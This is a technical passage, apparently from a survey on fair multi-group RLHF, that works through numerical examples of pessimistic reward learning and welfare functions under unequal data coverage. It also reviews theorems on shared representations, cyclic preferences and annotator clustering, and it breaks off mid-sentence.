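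There is one prompt with a reference response z, which is worth 0 to both a majority party and a minority party, and three other responses, a, b and c. Every comparison is between z and one of the other three, so this is the one-hot case, in which a party's uncertainty about a response is K/√N, where N is the number of times that party has compared the response with z. In this example, K = 4. The majority has made 1,600 comparisons for each of a, b and c, so its uncertainty is 4/40 = 0.1 for each. The minority has made 400 for a but only 25 each for b and c, so its uncertainty is 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b and c.

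Assume for now that every estimate happens to equal the true value. The pessimistic value is then the true value minus the uncertainty.

| Response | Majority: true value | Majority: pessimistic | Minority: true value | Minority: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.2 |
| b | 0 | −0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| c | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The majority likes a best and the minority likes b best, while c gives both parties at least 0.6. Under the true values, c is the best choice for all three kinds of welfare. Its average is 0.65, compared with 0.5 for both a and b, and its minimum is 0.6, compared with 0 for every other response. The pessimistic scores lead to a different choice. The Nash column is computed after adding 2 to each value.

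| Response | Egalitarian score | Utilitarian score | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.2 | **0.35** | **2.28** |
| b | −0.1 | 0.05 | 2.04 |
| c | −0.1 | 0.20 | 2.18 |
| z | **0** | 0 | 2.00 |

Egalitarian pessimism returns the reference, because the reference has a certain value of 0, while the minority's 25 comparisons of c are consistent with a value as low as −0.1. Each party forgoes at least 0.6 as a result. The guarantee still holds, because the actual loss of 0.6 is below the computable egalitarian bound for c, which is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8.

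Utilitarian pessimism picks a, the majority's favourite, because weighting the two parties equally does not make up for unequal information about their values. The true averages of a and b are equal, since each is worth 1 to one party and 0 to the other. Their scores differ by 0.30 only because the minority's uncertainty, which counts for half, is 0.6 larger for b than for a.

The rule does not inherently favour the larger party. If the minority had compared b with z 400 times and a with z only 25 times, the two scores would swap and the rule would choose b. The choice depends on which responses the small group has judged, and other people's tastes may influence that. If a developer draws the candidate responses from a model trained mostly on the majority's feedback, the minority will mainly judge responses like a.

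### The constant in Nash welfare, and lotteries

If the added constant is between 0.2 and 0.43 instead of 2, Nash pessimism chooses c, because the minority's pessimistic value for a is then so close to zero that it pulls a's geometric mean down. Above 0.43 it chooses a. Zhong and colleagues require the constant to be larger than their model's limit on the size of any reward, which is at least 1.22 in this example, so their version of the rule chooses a.

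*Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead sets a small positive floor on rewards after its offline method subtracts the penalty for uncertainty. The analysis also assumes that each agent's pessimistic return is positive and not too small, since some fairness objectives are unbounded when a return is near zero. In this example, such a floor gives the minority the same tiny value for *a* and *c*, so the majority's preference breaks the tie and the Nash choice is again *a*.

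The example also relies on the policy giving the same response every time. Zhong and colleagues restrict their analysis of rewards to deterministic policies of this kind. A policy that tosses a fair coin between b and c would have an egalitarian score of 0.23, which beats z. The minority's uncertainty about this lottery is

4 · √(0.25/25 + 0.25/25) ≈ 0.57,

less than the 0.8 for either response alone, because the confidence set does not allow both estimates to be wrong by the full amount at once. The lottery's pessimistic value is therefore 0.85 − 0.57 = 0.28 for the minority, and 0.30 − 0.07 = 0.23 for the majority. Allowing lotteries helps here, though the majority's true value from this one is only 0.3, half of what c would give it.

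### Whose comparisons change the choice

Suppose the minority compares c with z another 75 times, for 100 in total, and the estimate stays at 0.7. The minority's uncertainty about c falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and its pessimistic value for c rises from −0.1 to 0.3. The scores of c are now 0.3 under egalitarian welfare, 0.40 under utilitarian welfare and 2.40 under Nash welfare. Each is the highest in its column, so all three rules choose c.

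Fewer comparisons would have been enough to change the choice: 8 more under the egalitarian rule, 18 under the Nash rule and 40 under the utilitarian rule. The egalitarian rule needs the fewest because c only has to beat the reference, whose score is 0. Under the utilitarian rule, c has to beat a, for which the majority has a strong and well-documented preference.

The effect of the comparisons also depends on which option the minority judges. If the same 75 comparisons were about b, they would raise the minority's pessimistic value for b from 0.2 to 0.6 but change none of the three choices, because b has no value to the majority. Comparisons about a would only confirm that the minority does not care for it.

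No number of extra comparisons from the majority changes any of the choices either. Even if the majority's values were known exactly, the minority's column would be the same as before:

- Under egalitarian welfare, a stays at −0.2 and c at −0.1. The score of b rises towards 0 but remains below it for any finite number of comparisons, so the rule still returns z.
- Under utilitarian welfare, c can reach at most 0.25, and a already has 0.35.
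- Under Nash welfare, c can reach at most 2.22, and a already has 2.28.

Eight comparisons by the minority therefore have an effect on the egalitarian choice that a million by the majority cannot have, as long as the algorithm estimates each party's values from that party's comparisons alone.

### The same data without pessimism

A rule without pessimism chooses c in this example under all three welfare functions, so it does better than a pessimistic rule each time. But the example assumes that the estimates are exact, which removes the risk that pessimism guards against.

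If the data are the same but the minority's true value for c is −0.1, a slight dislike, then the estimate of 0.7 from its 25 comparisons is too high by 0.8. Such an error is unlucky but just within the stated uncertainty. The rule without pessimism still chooses c, which now has a true average of 0.25, against 0.5 for a, and leaves the minority worse off than the reference would. It is also the wrong choice under Nash welfare. The pessimistic rule again chooses z under egalitarian welfare and a under the other two, and now no other response would do better under the corresponding welfare function.

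The records are identical in the two cases, so no rule can choose c in the first and avoid it in the second. Pessimism protects a group from confident mistakes about what it wants by penalizing every response the group has hardly judged, which may include the ones it would like best.

A smaller error is enough to make the utilitarian version of the rule without pessimism select the wrong policy. The average for c falls below that for a once the minority's true value for c is under 0.4, which takes an overestimate of only 0.3.

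The danger grows with the number of rarely judged responses, because the rule picks the highest estimate among them. Suppose 50 responses are added to the original values, each worth 0.6 to the majority and −0.1 to the minority, and each with 25 minority comparisons. Suppose also that an uncertainty of 0.8 corresponds to two standard errors, that the minority's errors on the new responses are independent and normally distributed, and that all the other estimates are exact. Each new response then has about a 2 per cent chance of an estimate high enough to beat c on average, and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 68 per cent. A pessimistic rule must use wider intervals to cover all the responses at once, but the width only needs to grow like the square root of the logarithm of the number of responses.

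*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) measures the effect in a simulation with one poorly covered action. Without pessimism, the policy chose that action 49 per cent of the time at first, and 2 per cent of the time once there were more data. Subtracting 0.75 standard deviations from each estimate lowered these figures to 23 and 0.1 per cent. It also raised the average value of the policy at all five sample sizes, by 0.053 at the smallest and 0.004 at the largest. Both versions used the same cautious training step, so the gain comes only from the final choice of action. Both nearly stopped choosing the poorly covered action as the data grew, which suggests that it was seldom the best. The version without pessimism could easily do better in a simulation where that action was usually the best.

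### When the well-judged responses are the wrong ones

Neither rule is better on every problem. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) study how to choose one option using a fixed set of numerical observations. They compare the pessimistic and greedy rules with an optimistic one, which picks the option with the highest upper confidence limit. In the worst case over all problems with the same number of observations of each option, each rule can lose an amount of order 1/√n, up to logarithmic factors, where n is the count for the least-observed option.

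The three rules perform very differently on individual problems. Pessimism does well when at least one good option has plenty of data, but if all the well-observed options are bad, it picks one of them. Optimism does well when there is a good option and every worse option has plenty of data, even if the good one has hardly any. Xiao and colleagues also prove that no algorithm comes within a constant factor of the best achievable loss on every problem.

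This is consistent with the proof by Zhu and colleagues that pessimism is optimal up to a constant, because they consider only problems in which the coverage coefficient of the best policy stays below a cap. Xiao and colleagues fix only the number of observations of each option, so the best option may be the one with the fewest. They defend pessimism on the narrower ground that its loss is small whenever the value of the best option is easy to estimate. That condition fails for the minority in the example, because its two best responses are the two it has barely judged.

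One of their results favours pessimism more broadly. Suppose that chance decides which m of the k options have plenty of data. Pessimism then has a smaller upper bound on its loss than optimism with probability at least

1 − m!(k − m)!/k!,

which is 5/6 when two of four options are well observed. In their simulations, the share of problems on which pessimism beats both other rules approaches 1 as the number of options grows. It is doubtful whether this carries over to a small group, because chance rarely decides which responses the group has judged. If the candidates come from a model that reflects other people's preferences, the responses the group would like best are the ones most likely to be missing.

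Another cautious rule is to minimize the largest possible regret, meaning the shortfall from the best option. Jiang and Xie point out that this can lead to a different choice from maximizing the lowest possible value. Let each value in the original example vary freely within its interval. Under egalitarian welfare, z may fall short of the best response by as much as 0.7, because c may be worth that much to the worse-off party. Response c can fall short by at most 0.3, which happens if c is worth −0.1 to the minority and a is worth 0.2. The regret rule therefore selects c. Under utilitarian welfare, a and c tie, each with a largest possible regret of 0.75. Choosing c under egalitarian welfare removes the protection that the reference gave the minority, who may now end up with −0.1.

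## Can other groups' data make up for a small group's missing data?

In the example with four responses, extra comparisons from the majority could not change the choice, because the algorithm estimated each party's values from that party's comparisons alone. Other groups' data can help the minority only if some assumption links the minority's preferences to those of the other groups.

Suppose the developer also has data from many other groups, and in all of them the value of c is 0.6 times the value of a plus 0.7 times the value of b. The majority and the minority fit this pattern too, with values of 0.6 and 0.7 for c. If the algorithm assumes the pattern, the minority's comparisons of a and b become evidence about c. By themselves they would leave an uncertainty of

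4 · √(0.6²/400 + 0.7²/25) ≈ 0.57.

Combined with the 25 direct comparisons of c, they reduce the minority's uncertainty about c from 0.8 to 0.47, and its pessimistic value for c rises from −0.1 to 0.23. The other intervals shrink a little as well, and the scores become:

| Response | Egalitarian score | Utilitarian score | Nash score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −0.20 | 0.36 | 2.29 |
| b | −0.09 | 0.13 | 2.12 |
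| c | **0.23** | **0.38** | **2.38** |
| z | 0 | 0 | 2.00 |

All three rules now choose c, although the minority has made no new comparisons.

### The shared subspace and a party's own weights

Under this pattern, two numbers determine a group's values for all three responses. The general form of the assumption is that the d reward weights of party m are

θ_m = U α_m,

where U is an unknown matrix with d rows and r orthonormal columns, the same for every party, and α_m is a list of r numbers that belongs to party m. The columns of U span the shared subspace. Every party's comparisons help to locate it, but only party m's own comparisons carry information about α_m.

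Zhong and colleagues prove how much this helps in Theorem 1 of the first version of their paper, which is Theorem 3.3 in the current one. If each of M parties supplies n comparisons, then up to a constant factor the squared confidence radius is

r²/n + (d r² log d + r log(M/δ)) / (Mn),

compared with (d + log(M/δ))/n when each party is on its own. The method is maximum likelihood over U and all the α_m together, and the proof has three steps.

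**Total error.** As with one party, the negative log-likelihood curves upwards, so the random part of its gradient limits the error. The model has about dr unknown numbers in U and Mr in the parties' own weights. The squared errors of all parties, each in its own Σ_m norm and multiplied by n, therefore add up to at most the order of

T = Mr + d r log d + log(M/δ).

This is not yet a useful guarantee for any one party, because nearly all of the total could fall on a single group.

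**The subspace.** Let Θ be the matrix with the parties' true weights as columns, Θ̂ its estimate, and Û the estimate of U. The Davis–Kahan theorem states that two matrices that are close to each other have similar column spaces, provided the smallest relevant singular value is not too small. In this case the argument is short. Let P be the projection that removes everything inside the estimated subspace. Then PΘ̂ = 0, so PΘ = P(Θ − Θ̂), and

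‖PU‖ · σ_r(Θ) ≤ ‖Θ − Θ̂‖,

where σ_r(Θ) is the r-th largest singular value of Θ and the other norms are Frobenius norms. The factor ‖PU‖ measures how far the estimated subspace is from the true one. The first step limits the right-hand side to about √(T/n), as long as no party's covariance has an eigenvalue near zero. If the parties' weights spread evenly over the r directions, σ_r(Θ)² is about M/r. The squared distance between the subspaces is then of order rT/(Mn), which is the bound in the theorem.

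Once Û is fixed, the likelihood splits into one term per party, so the estimate of party m's weights, α̂_m, depends only on that party's comparisons. Estimating r weights from n comparisons adds a squared error of about r/n, which is absorbed by the larger r²/n term from the second step.

The printed bound seems to be missing a log(M/δ)/n term, without the extra division by M. A guarantee for every party at once should contain this term because more data from other parties does not reduce the chance errors in party m's own labels. A similar theorem in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) includes it. The correction is usually small, since log(M/δ) is about 10 for M = 1,000 and δ = 0.05.

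### How many groups it takes

The table shows the main terms of the squared radius multiplied by n, for d = 1,000 and r = 5. It leaves out constants and the terms with δ.

| Parties M | Shared subspace: r² + d r² log d / M | Separate estimation: d |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3,479 | 1,000 |
| 200 | 888 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 198 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 42 | 1,000 |

With 50 groups, the bound for shared learning is worse than that for separate learning. The two are equal at about 177 groups, or roughly r² log d, so the number of groups needed grows with the square of the subspace's dimension, r. With 1,000 groups, the radius for shared learning is a little under half that for separate learning.

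Fifty groups may still gain from each other's data, because the true break-even point may come much earlier than under this bound. The total in the first step, averaged over parties, is r + d r log d / M, which is 696 for 50 groups and already below 1,000. The second step multiplies this by r to turn the average into a guarantee for each party. Counting unknowns gives about 105 per party for 50 groups.

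The theorem's requirement that n be much larger than d + log(M/δ) is a more serious limitation for small groups. The first version says about r² samples, or 25 in this example, are enough to learn individual rewards, but the condition requires several thousand from every party. The second step needs that many because party m's covariance is an average of n rank-one matrices. With fewer than d comparisons, it has an eigenvalue of zero, and errors in that direction do not affect the Σ_m norm. The r² describes how fast the error falls once a party has plenty of data. For comparison, the reward model of InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with RLHF, has 4,096 features in its last layer.

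The theorem also assumes that all parties judge pairs drawn from the same distribution, whose covariance has no eigenvalue near zero. Every party then has the same coverage, up to sampling noise. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a group that has judged fewer or different responses, although such a group most needs other groups' data.

### Learning from large groups first

Few-shot learning offers a better method for such a group. It aims to learn a new task from a few examples by using what earlier tasks had in common. Tripuraneni and colleagues, and Du and colleagues, developed the theory for linear representations, and Zhong and colleagues build on their work. In this setting, the developer learns U from the large groups, holds it fixed, and uses the small group's comparisons only to estimate the r numbers in α_m.

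The small group's data then need to cover the target policy only within the subspace. Write w = μ(π) − v for the policy's average features relative to the reference. If U is known, the coverage coefficient becomes

c_m^U(π) = √( (Uᵀw)ᵀ (UᵀΣ_mU)⁻¹ (Uᵀw) ).

It is never larger than c_m(π), and the proof takes two lines:

c_m(π)² = max over all θ of (θ·w)² / (θᵀΣ_mθ), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

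c_m^U(π)² is the maximum of the same ratio over vectors of the form θ = Uα, and a maximum over fewer vectors cannot be larger.

The coefficient can fall from infinity to a modest number. With 200 comparisons and 1,000 features, Σ_m has rank at most 200, so the coefficient is infinite for most policies. But 200 comparisons can easily cover five directions.

The radius shrinks as well. Suppose the small group has 200 comparisons and the large groups have 10,000 each, with d = 1,000, r = 5 and δ = 0.05. Ignoring constants, estimating the small group separately gives a squared radius of about 1,003/200, or 5. If the subspace is known, the error in estimating the group's own weights contributes only about 8/200, or 0.04. Error in the subspace adds about 0.02 with 1,000 large groups and 0.35 with 50. So even 50 groups can help a small one a great deal when each has far more data. The earlier table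 shows no gain for 50 groups because it gives every group the same n.

The error in the subspace also directly affects a policy's value. Part of the small group's weights may lie outside Û, and this part can change the value by up to ‖PU‖·B·‖w‖. More comparisons from the small group do not reduce that term as long as the algorithm keeps Û fixed.

An algorithm that knows the subspace U exactly still needs the group's own data, because the lower bound for one badly covered party applies to that algorithm too.

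### A preference that no other group reveals

The four-response example also shows how borrowing can fail. Without the minority's 25 comparisons of c, separate estimation cannot determine the minority's value for c, and egalitarian pessimism returns the reference. With the borrowed pattern, the minority's estimated value for c is still 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.57, which gives a pessimistic value of 0.13, so the egalitarian rule chooses c.

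If the pattern holds for the minority, this is the best choice. But the minority may be an exception that likes b and slightly dislikes c (true value −0.1). Its records would look the same in either case, so the rule would still choose c and leave the minority worse off than under the reference. Pessimism does not prevent this, because the confidence set contains only weights that fit the pattern, and the true weights do not.

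Direct comparisons can test the pattern. Suppose the minority had made 25 comparisons of c, giving an estimate of −0.1 with an uncertainty of 0.8. The prediction from a and b is 0.7 with an uncertainty of 0.57. The two differ by 0.8, less than their combined uncertainty of 0.98, so the exception would go unnoticed. With 100 comparisons, the combined uncertainty would fall to 0.70, and the same difference would exceed it. A developer can run this check only on responses that the small group has judged.

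The theorems rule out this problem by assuming diversity. In the first version of the paper by Zhong and colleagues, the r-th singular value of Θ must be comparable to the largest, so every direction of the subspace must matter about equally to the parties as a whole. Park and colleagues require σ_r(Θ)² to be at least of order M/r. A single unusual group violates the condition, although the word "diversity" may suggest that such groups are allowed.

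Suppose one group puts weight h on a direction that matters to no other group. Then σ_r(Θ)² is at most h², however many other groups there are, while the largest singular value grows with M. For M = 1,000, d = 1,000, r = 5 and h = 1, the Davis–Kahan step bounds the squared distance between the subspaces by about 39,500/n, compared with 198/n when the weights are evenly spread. Separate estimation would give the unusual group 1,000/n. Adding more ordinary groups makes the bound worse for the unusual one, because T grows with M and σ_r(Θ) does not.

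The few-shot method fails more abruptly. If the large groups' weights have no component in a direction, the subspace learned from them omits that direction, and the method assigns the small group a weight of zero there.

### A learned representation and a new user

Park and colleagues replace the linear map with a general one, such as the lower layers of a neural network, which turns a response into k numbers. Each user has k weights of their own. The first of their two theorems covers the N users whose data trained the representation. The second covers a new user with N_p comparisons who takes the representation as given. In both, the loss is of order

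C_i · √( k · log 𝒩 / (N·N_p) + (k + log(1/δ)) / N_p ),

where C_i is the user's coverage coefficient and log 𝒩 measures the size of the class of reward functions. I have left out the constants that depend on the choice model and a regularization term, and for existing users log(1/δ) becomes log(N/δ). In the linear case log 𝒩 is about dk + Nk, up to a logarithm, so the first term becomes (dk²/N + k²)/N_p. This has the same form as the bound of Zhong and colleagues.

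The theorem for new users is the closest published result to the few-shot route described above, but it doesn't use the smaller coefficient. It uses C_i, the largest ratio, over the whole class of reward functions, between the error in a policy's value and the typical error on the comparisons. In the linear case, any weight vector lies in some k-dimensional subspace, so C_i is as large as the full coefficient c_m. A new user who has judged only a few directions can therefore have an infinite C_i even if the learned representation is nearly perfect. Both theorems also assume that sample covariances are accurate for all candidate representations at once, which takes about d comparisons in the linear case. This requirement should be avoidable for a new user, because their data wasn't used to choose the representation.

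Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound for personalized policies. If every user's coefficient is at most Λ, each user's worst-case loss is at least of order Λ·√(k/N_p), regardless of how many other users there are.

The personalization experiment used summaries of Reddit posts and reward models built from two language models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B. The training data included 5,373 comparisons from each of the five annotators who had made the most. One personalized version froze the first 70 per cent of the network's layers as the representation and trained the rest. On Llama 3, it predicted held-out choices significantly better than a single model for everyone. A second version, which froze the whole network and trained only a final linear layer, did worse than the first. This result fits poorly with the linear theory, which treats the features as fixed. The experiment did not use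 pessimism, so it provides evidence about personalized reward models but not about the coverage term.

### Shared low-rank adaptation

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by freezing each large weight matrix and adding the product of two thin ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, share one of the thin matrices among all users and give each user their own version of the other. Their theorem, unlike those above, allows the users' true weights to fit the shared structure inexactly. The squared loss bound for user i includes a misfit term b_i, the squared distance between the user's true adaptation and its part in the best shared approximation of rank k.

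This term describes the problem of the unusual group. The best approximation minimizes the sum of squared errors over all users, so it keeps the directions that matter most across all of them. Suppose 99 users fit the shared structure exactly and one has a component of size 1 outside it, which the approximation drops. The average misfit is 0.01, but that user's misfit is 1, and more data from anyone will not reduce it while k stays the same. Liu and colleagues give a bound on the average loss over users. The bound includes only the average misfit, through a term for the leftover variation, so it can be small even when one user's loss is large.

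Sharing also helps less here than in the linear model. If the adapted matrix has d₁ rows and d₂ columns, each user still has k·d₂ numbers to estimate from their own comparisons. For d₁ = d₂ = 1,000 and k = 5, that is 5,000 numbers, compared with 10,000 without sharing, and adding more users cannot reduce it further. In the linear model, each user would have only five numbers to estimate.

The bound has no explicit coverage coefficient. Its confidence set is a ball with the same width in every direction, so the penalty for a direction does not depend on how often the user has judged that direction. Such a ball can shrink around the true parameters only if the comparisons explore every direction, so the bound's constant must depend on coverage.

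On the same Reddit data, with 5,373 comparisons from each of the five busiest annotators, the best shared versions predicted 74.65 per cent of held-out choices with Llama 3 and 66.93 per cent with GPT-J. Park and colleagues' method reached 73.25 and 66.13 per cent. With 6,190 test comparisons, each figure has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the 0.8-point difference on GPT-J is small. Both language models have 4,096 features in their last layer, so even these annotators have only about 1.3 times as many comparisons as features. Sharing can evidently help even when the theorems' conditions are not met. But all five annotators had the same large amount of data, and neither experiment shows what happens to a sixth annotator with 50 comparisons.

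### Predicting a group's weights from its attributes

A stronger assumption makes it possible to borrow even α_m. Lee, Sun and Liu (2024), in *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, describe each annotator by a list x of d_x attributes, such as age and education, and model the reward as

r(x, s, a) = xᵀ Θ φ(s, a),

where Θ is now an unknown matrix of rank r with d_x rows and one column for each of the d_φ features. A person's reward weights are Θᵀx, so the model assigns weights to people who have never compared anything. If x only records which party someone belongs to, with a 1 in place m and zeros elsewhere, the model reduces to the one with separate parties, and a party without data gets no help with its own weights.

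Take three attributes: a constant 1, whether the person is old, and whether the person speaks a minority language. Suppose the data contain young majority speakers, old majority speakers and young minority speakers, but no old minority speakers. Then the weights of the missing group follow from the other three:

(old majority) + (young minority) − (young majority).

The prediction is correct if the effects of age and language add up. If old minority speakers have a concern that neither effect explains, the prediction is wrong, and the other three groups' data cannot reveal that concern. Lee and colleagues motivate their method with the example of using college students' feedback for a model meant for preschool children. There too, the result depends on whether the assumed relation with age holds for children that young.

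Their algorithm uses part of the data to estimate the low-rank structure and the rest to re-estimate the parameters within it, and then applies pessimism. According to the paper, the loss is of order

√( ((d_x + d_φ)·r + log(1/δ)) / n ),

where n counts the comparisons of all annotators together. Without the low-rank assumption, d_x·d_φ takes the place of (d_x + d_φ)·r. For 20 attributes, 4,096 features and rank 5, this reduces 81,920 to 20,580 and halves the bound.

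The coverage assumption is that the data cover every combination of an attribute direction and a feature direction. Lee and colleagues point out that different annotators may judge different pairs, which Zhong and colleagues do not allow. But a small group still weakens the guarantee. If x records only party membership and a party supplies 1 per cent of the comparisons, the smallest eigenvalue of the combined covariance is at most 1 per cent of what it would be for that party's data alone. The coefficient for that party's value is then ten times as large, a factor that the stated rate does not show.

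The method performed better than a greedy policy and a pessimistic policy without the low-rank structure, both in simulations and on PersonalLLM, a benchmark that uses varied reward models as users. Its advantage was largest when the rank was low and the number of features was high.

### When everyone has the same reward

Borrowing works best when the parties differ only in their data. If every party has the same weights θ, the algorithm can pool all comparisons, and the error in the value of a policy is proportional to

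√( wᵀ (n₁Σ₁ + … + n_MΣ_M)⁻¹ w ).

Adding a party's data can only reduce this expression, so it is never larger than it would be with the best-covered party's data alone. In the earlier example, one group has judged only tone and the other only accuracy. If the groups have separate rewards, almost no policies are covered by both groups' data, but if they share one reward, their pooled data cover every policy.

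In federated offline reinforcement learning, several agents hold separate data sets about the same task and exchange model updates instead of raw data. Woo and colleagues proved in 2024 that, in this setting, it is enough for the agents' data to cover the optimal policy jointly, even if no single agent's data cover it. The result does not carry over to groups that disagree. If one group judged only tone and another judged only accuracy, the pooled estimate assigns the first group's view of tone to the second group, even if the second group has a different view.

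## What changes if preferences are cyclic, groups are unknown or annotators are strategic?

The guarantees so far assume that every party's choices follow from rewards, that each comparison is labeled with the right party, and that annotators answer honestly. If one of these assumptions fails, each group's coverage still matters, but the data have to cover different things.

### Preferences without rewards

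A party has cyclic preferences if it prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. No reward function r can produce this pattern, because r(a) would have to be larger than itself. Majority preferences can also be cyclic even if each party has a consistent ranking. Suppose three parties rank three responses as a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b. Then two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

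For such cases, Zhong and colleagues give a second method that does not use rewards. For each prompt, party m has a preference matrix with one entry for every pair of responses:

G_m(a, b) = 2 · Pr(party m prefers a to b) − 1.

This entry, the margin of a over b, is 1 if the party always prefers a, 0 if it is indifferent and −1 if it always prefers b. The method averages the parties' matrices into one matrix G and looks for a von Neumann winner, a lottery over responses with an average margin of at least 0 against every response. Such a lottery always exists because G defines a game in which two players each choose a response and score its margin over the other's. The game is zero-sum and symmetric, so by the minimax theorem each player has a lottery with an average score of at least 0 whatever the other chooses. In the cycle above, the winner chooses each response with probability 1/3.

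If choices do follow the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of Δ gives a margin of tanh(Δ/2). With one or two parties, the von Neumann winner then agrees with the utilitarian choice at each prompt, because the sum of two margins has the same sign as the sum of the two gaps. With three parties they can differ. Suppose one party prefers a to b by 4 and the other two prefer b to a by 1.5 each. The gaps add up to 1 in favour of a, but the margins are 0.96, −0.64 and −0.64, so b wins by an average margin of 0.10. Since no margin can exceed 1, a small group with very strong preferences has less influence on the von Neumann winner than on the utilitarian choice.

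### Why the data must cover the opponents

The algorithm estimates G_m(a, b) as party m's choices of a minus its choices of b, divided by n_m(a, b), the number of times it has judged the pair. If the party has never judged the pair, the estimate is 0. The algorithm averages the estimates over the parties and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty,

β(a, b) = √(2L / min over m of n_m(a, b)), with L = log(4MSA²/δ),

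where S is the number of prompts and A the number of responses, and a count of 1 replaces a count of 0. It then solves the game with the reduced margins. According to Theorem 4.1 in the current version of the paper, with probability at least 1 − δ no other lottery beats the result by an average margin of more than

ε = 8A · L · √(C*/n).

Here C* is a ratio of two probabilities, maximized over all pairs, prompts and opponents. The numerator is the probability that the pair comes up when the true winner plays against the opponent, and the denominator is the probability that the pair occurs in the data.

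The proof shows that the learned lottery's worst true margin is at least −2 times an average of β over the pairs that arise when the true winner plays against the opponent's best lottery in the reduced game. The opponent's lottery depends on the estimates, and it may well put weight on responses that the parties have seldom compared with the winner.

No algorithm can avoid this requirement. Suppose that v and w both beat all other responses, but nobody has compared them with each other. Either could beat the other by a margin of g, and the data would look the same. As in the earlier case of a party without data, any lottery between the two loses by at least g/2 in one of the two cases. Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing both with a third response would show which of the two wins, but this inference fails when preferences need not come from rewards.

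Coverage therefore requires more data. Take one prompt with ten responses, and suppose the winner always gives the same response. C* is 45 if the data contain all 45 pairs equally often, and 9, the minimum, if they contain only the nine pairs that include the winner's response. In the one-hot case with rewards, the corresponding quantity is the squared coefficient, which can be close to 1. C* also grows as prompts become rarer, so the theorem suits a small set of recurring prompts better than open conversation. Its constants are also large. With ten parties, δ = 0.05 and C* = 9, guaranteeing an ε of 0.1 takes about 730 million comparisons per party.

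### The smallest count and the average

Theorem 4.1 assumes that all parties judge pairs drawn from the same distribution, so its C* is the same for every party. Differences between groups enter only through β, which uses the smallest count among the parties.

As with utilitarian welfare, the proof could stop earlier. Lemma C.3 limits each party's error to √(2L/n_m), averages these limits, and only then replaces every count with the smallest. The rest of the argument needs only a valid limit on the error of the averaged matrix, so the average would do:

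β(a, b) = (1/M) · Σ √(2L / n_m(a, b)).

If every party has judged the pair at least once, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on the error of an average, gives a tighter bound of √(2L · Σ 1/n_m) / M, because the parties' errors are independent and partly cancel.

The choice of penalty can change the policy. Suppose there are ten parties, one prompt and two responses, v and w. Nine parties have each judged the pair 400 times, and the tenth has judged it 4 times. The estimated average margin of v over w is 0.3, and δ is 0.05.

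| Penalty based on | Size of penalty | Probability of giving v |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest count | 2.01 | 0.57 |
| Average of the parties' limits | 0.38 | 0.89 |
| Hoeffding's inequality | 0.21 | 1 |

The first penalty exceeds 2, the largest possible error, so the lottery stays close to a coin toss despite 3,604 comparisons. When data were sparse in the reward setting, the egalitarian rule returned the reference policy, but here the result is a more even lottery.

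If a party has never judged a pair, its estimated margin for that pair is 0. This is wrong by at most 1, so it adds at most 1/M to the error of the average. The error bound therefore still depends on each party's coverage, but only through an average over parties. For a rule that maximized the worst-off party's margin, the bound would still depend on the largest error of any party.

Theorem 4.3 limits how often the learned lottery gives a response b when every party prefers the same alternative a. It assumes a strong form of transitivity: if a party prefers x to y, then x does at least as well as y against every other response. The probability of b is then at most √(ε / G(a, b)). When everyone always prefers a, an ε of 0.04 limits this probability to 20 per cent, and halving the limit takes sixteen times as much data. The limit is weaker if the parties prefer a only slightly. Zhong and colleagues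 show with an example that transitivity is necessary. If all parties share the same strict cycle over three responses, the winner gives each response a third of the time, although for each one there is another that every party prefers.

### Finding groups from their choices

Park and colleagues propose a clustering method for data sets that record who made each comparison but not which group that person belongs to. Starting from their learned representation, the method fits K reward functions and assigns each annotator to the one that makes that person's choices most probable. It chooses the rewards and assignments together to maximize the total likelihood, then trains one policy per cluster. A developer who needs a single policy could instead combine the clusters' rewards with a welfare function.

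The error in the fit has three parts, up to a common constant:

√(log(2K/δ) / N_p) + √(kK · log(N_p/k) / N_p) + average discrepancy,

where N_p is the number of comparisons per annotator and k is the number of weights in each reward function. The discrepancy measures how far an annotator's data differ from the pooled data of their cluster. It is the largest difference, over all rewards in the class, between the average log-likelihood of the two data sets. More clusters reduce the discrepancy but increase the other two parts.

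A small group can lose out in this trade-off. Suppose k = 5 and N_p = 200, and 1 per cent of the annotators form a group whose discrepancy is 1 if they share a cluster with others. Giving them a third cluster would reduce the average discrepancy by about 0.01 but raise the middle term from 0.43 to 0.53, so a developer who chose K to minimize this bound would merge the group with a larger one. The final guarantee limits only the total loss over all annotators, so the bound can be small even if the small group does badly.

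The guarantee also requires every annotator's data to cover every policy, with a coefficient below a common limit. This condition applies to each person's data instead of each group's pooled data, and few annotators could meet it. The pessimistic methods need coverage only of the comparator, but the clustering method is not pessimistic. Park and colleagues explain that pessimism would require a confidence set for every possible assignment of annotators to clusters.

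### Majority annotators in a small group's cluster

Comparisons cannot always identify hidden groups. Even when they can, separating a small group from a large one takes many comparisons per person. Suppose 950 majority annotators prefer a to b by a reward gap of 1, and 50 minority annotators prefer b to a by 1. The developer knows both gaps and assigns each person to the likelier group after five comparisons of a with b. Each person has a 12 per cent chance of being assigned to the wrong group, so the minority's cluster contains about 118 majority annotators and only 44 minority annotators. After 25 comparisons per person, the error rate is 0.7 per cent, and about 6 of the 56 people in the cluster belong to the majority.

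Once such assignments are fixed, more data do not remove the bias. Suppose that a cluster has 25 annotators, 5 of whom belong to the majority, and that all of them compare response a with the reference z equally often. The minority slightly dislikes a (a gap of −0.3) and chooses it 43 per cent of the time. The majority likes it by 3 and chooses it 95 per cent of the time. The cluster as a whole then chooses a with probability

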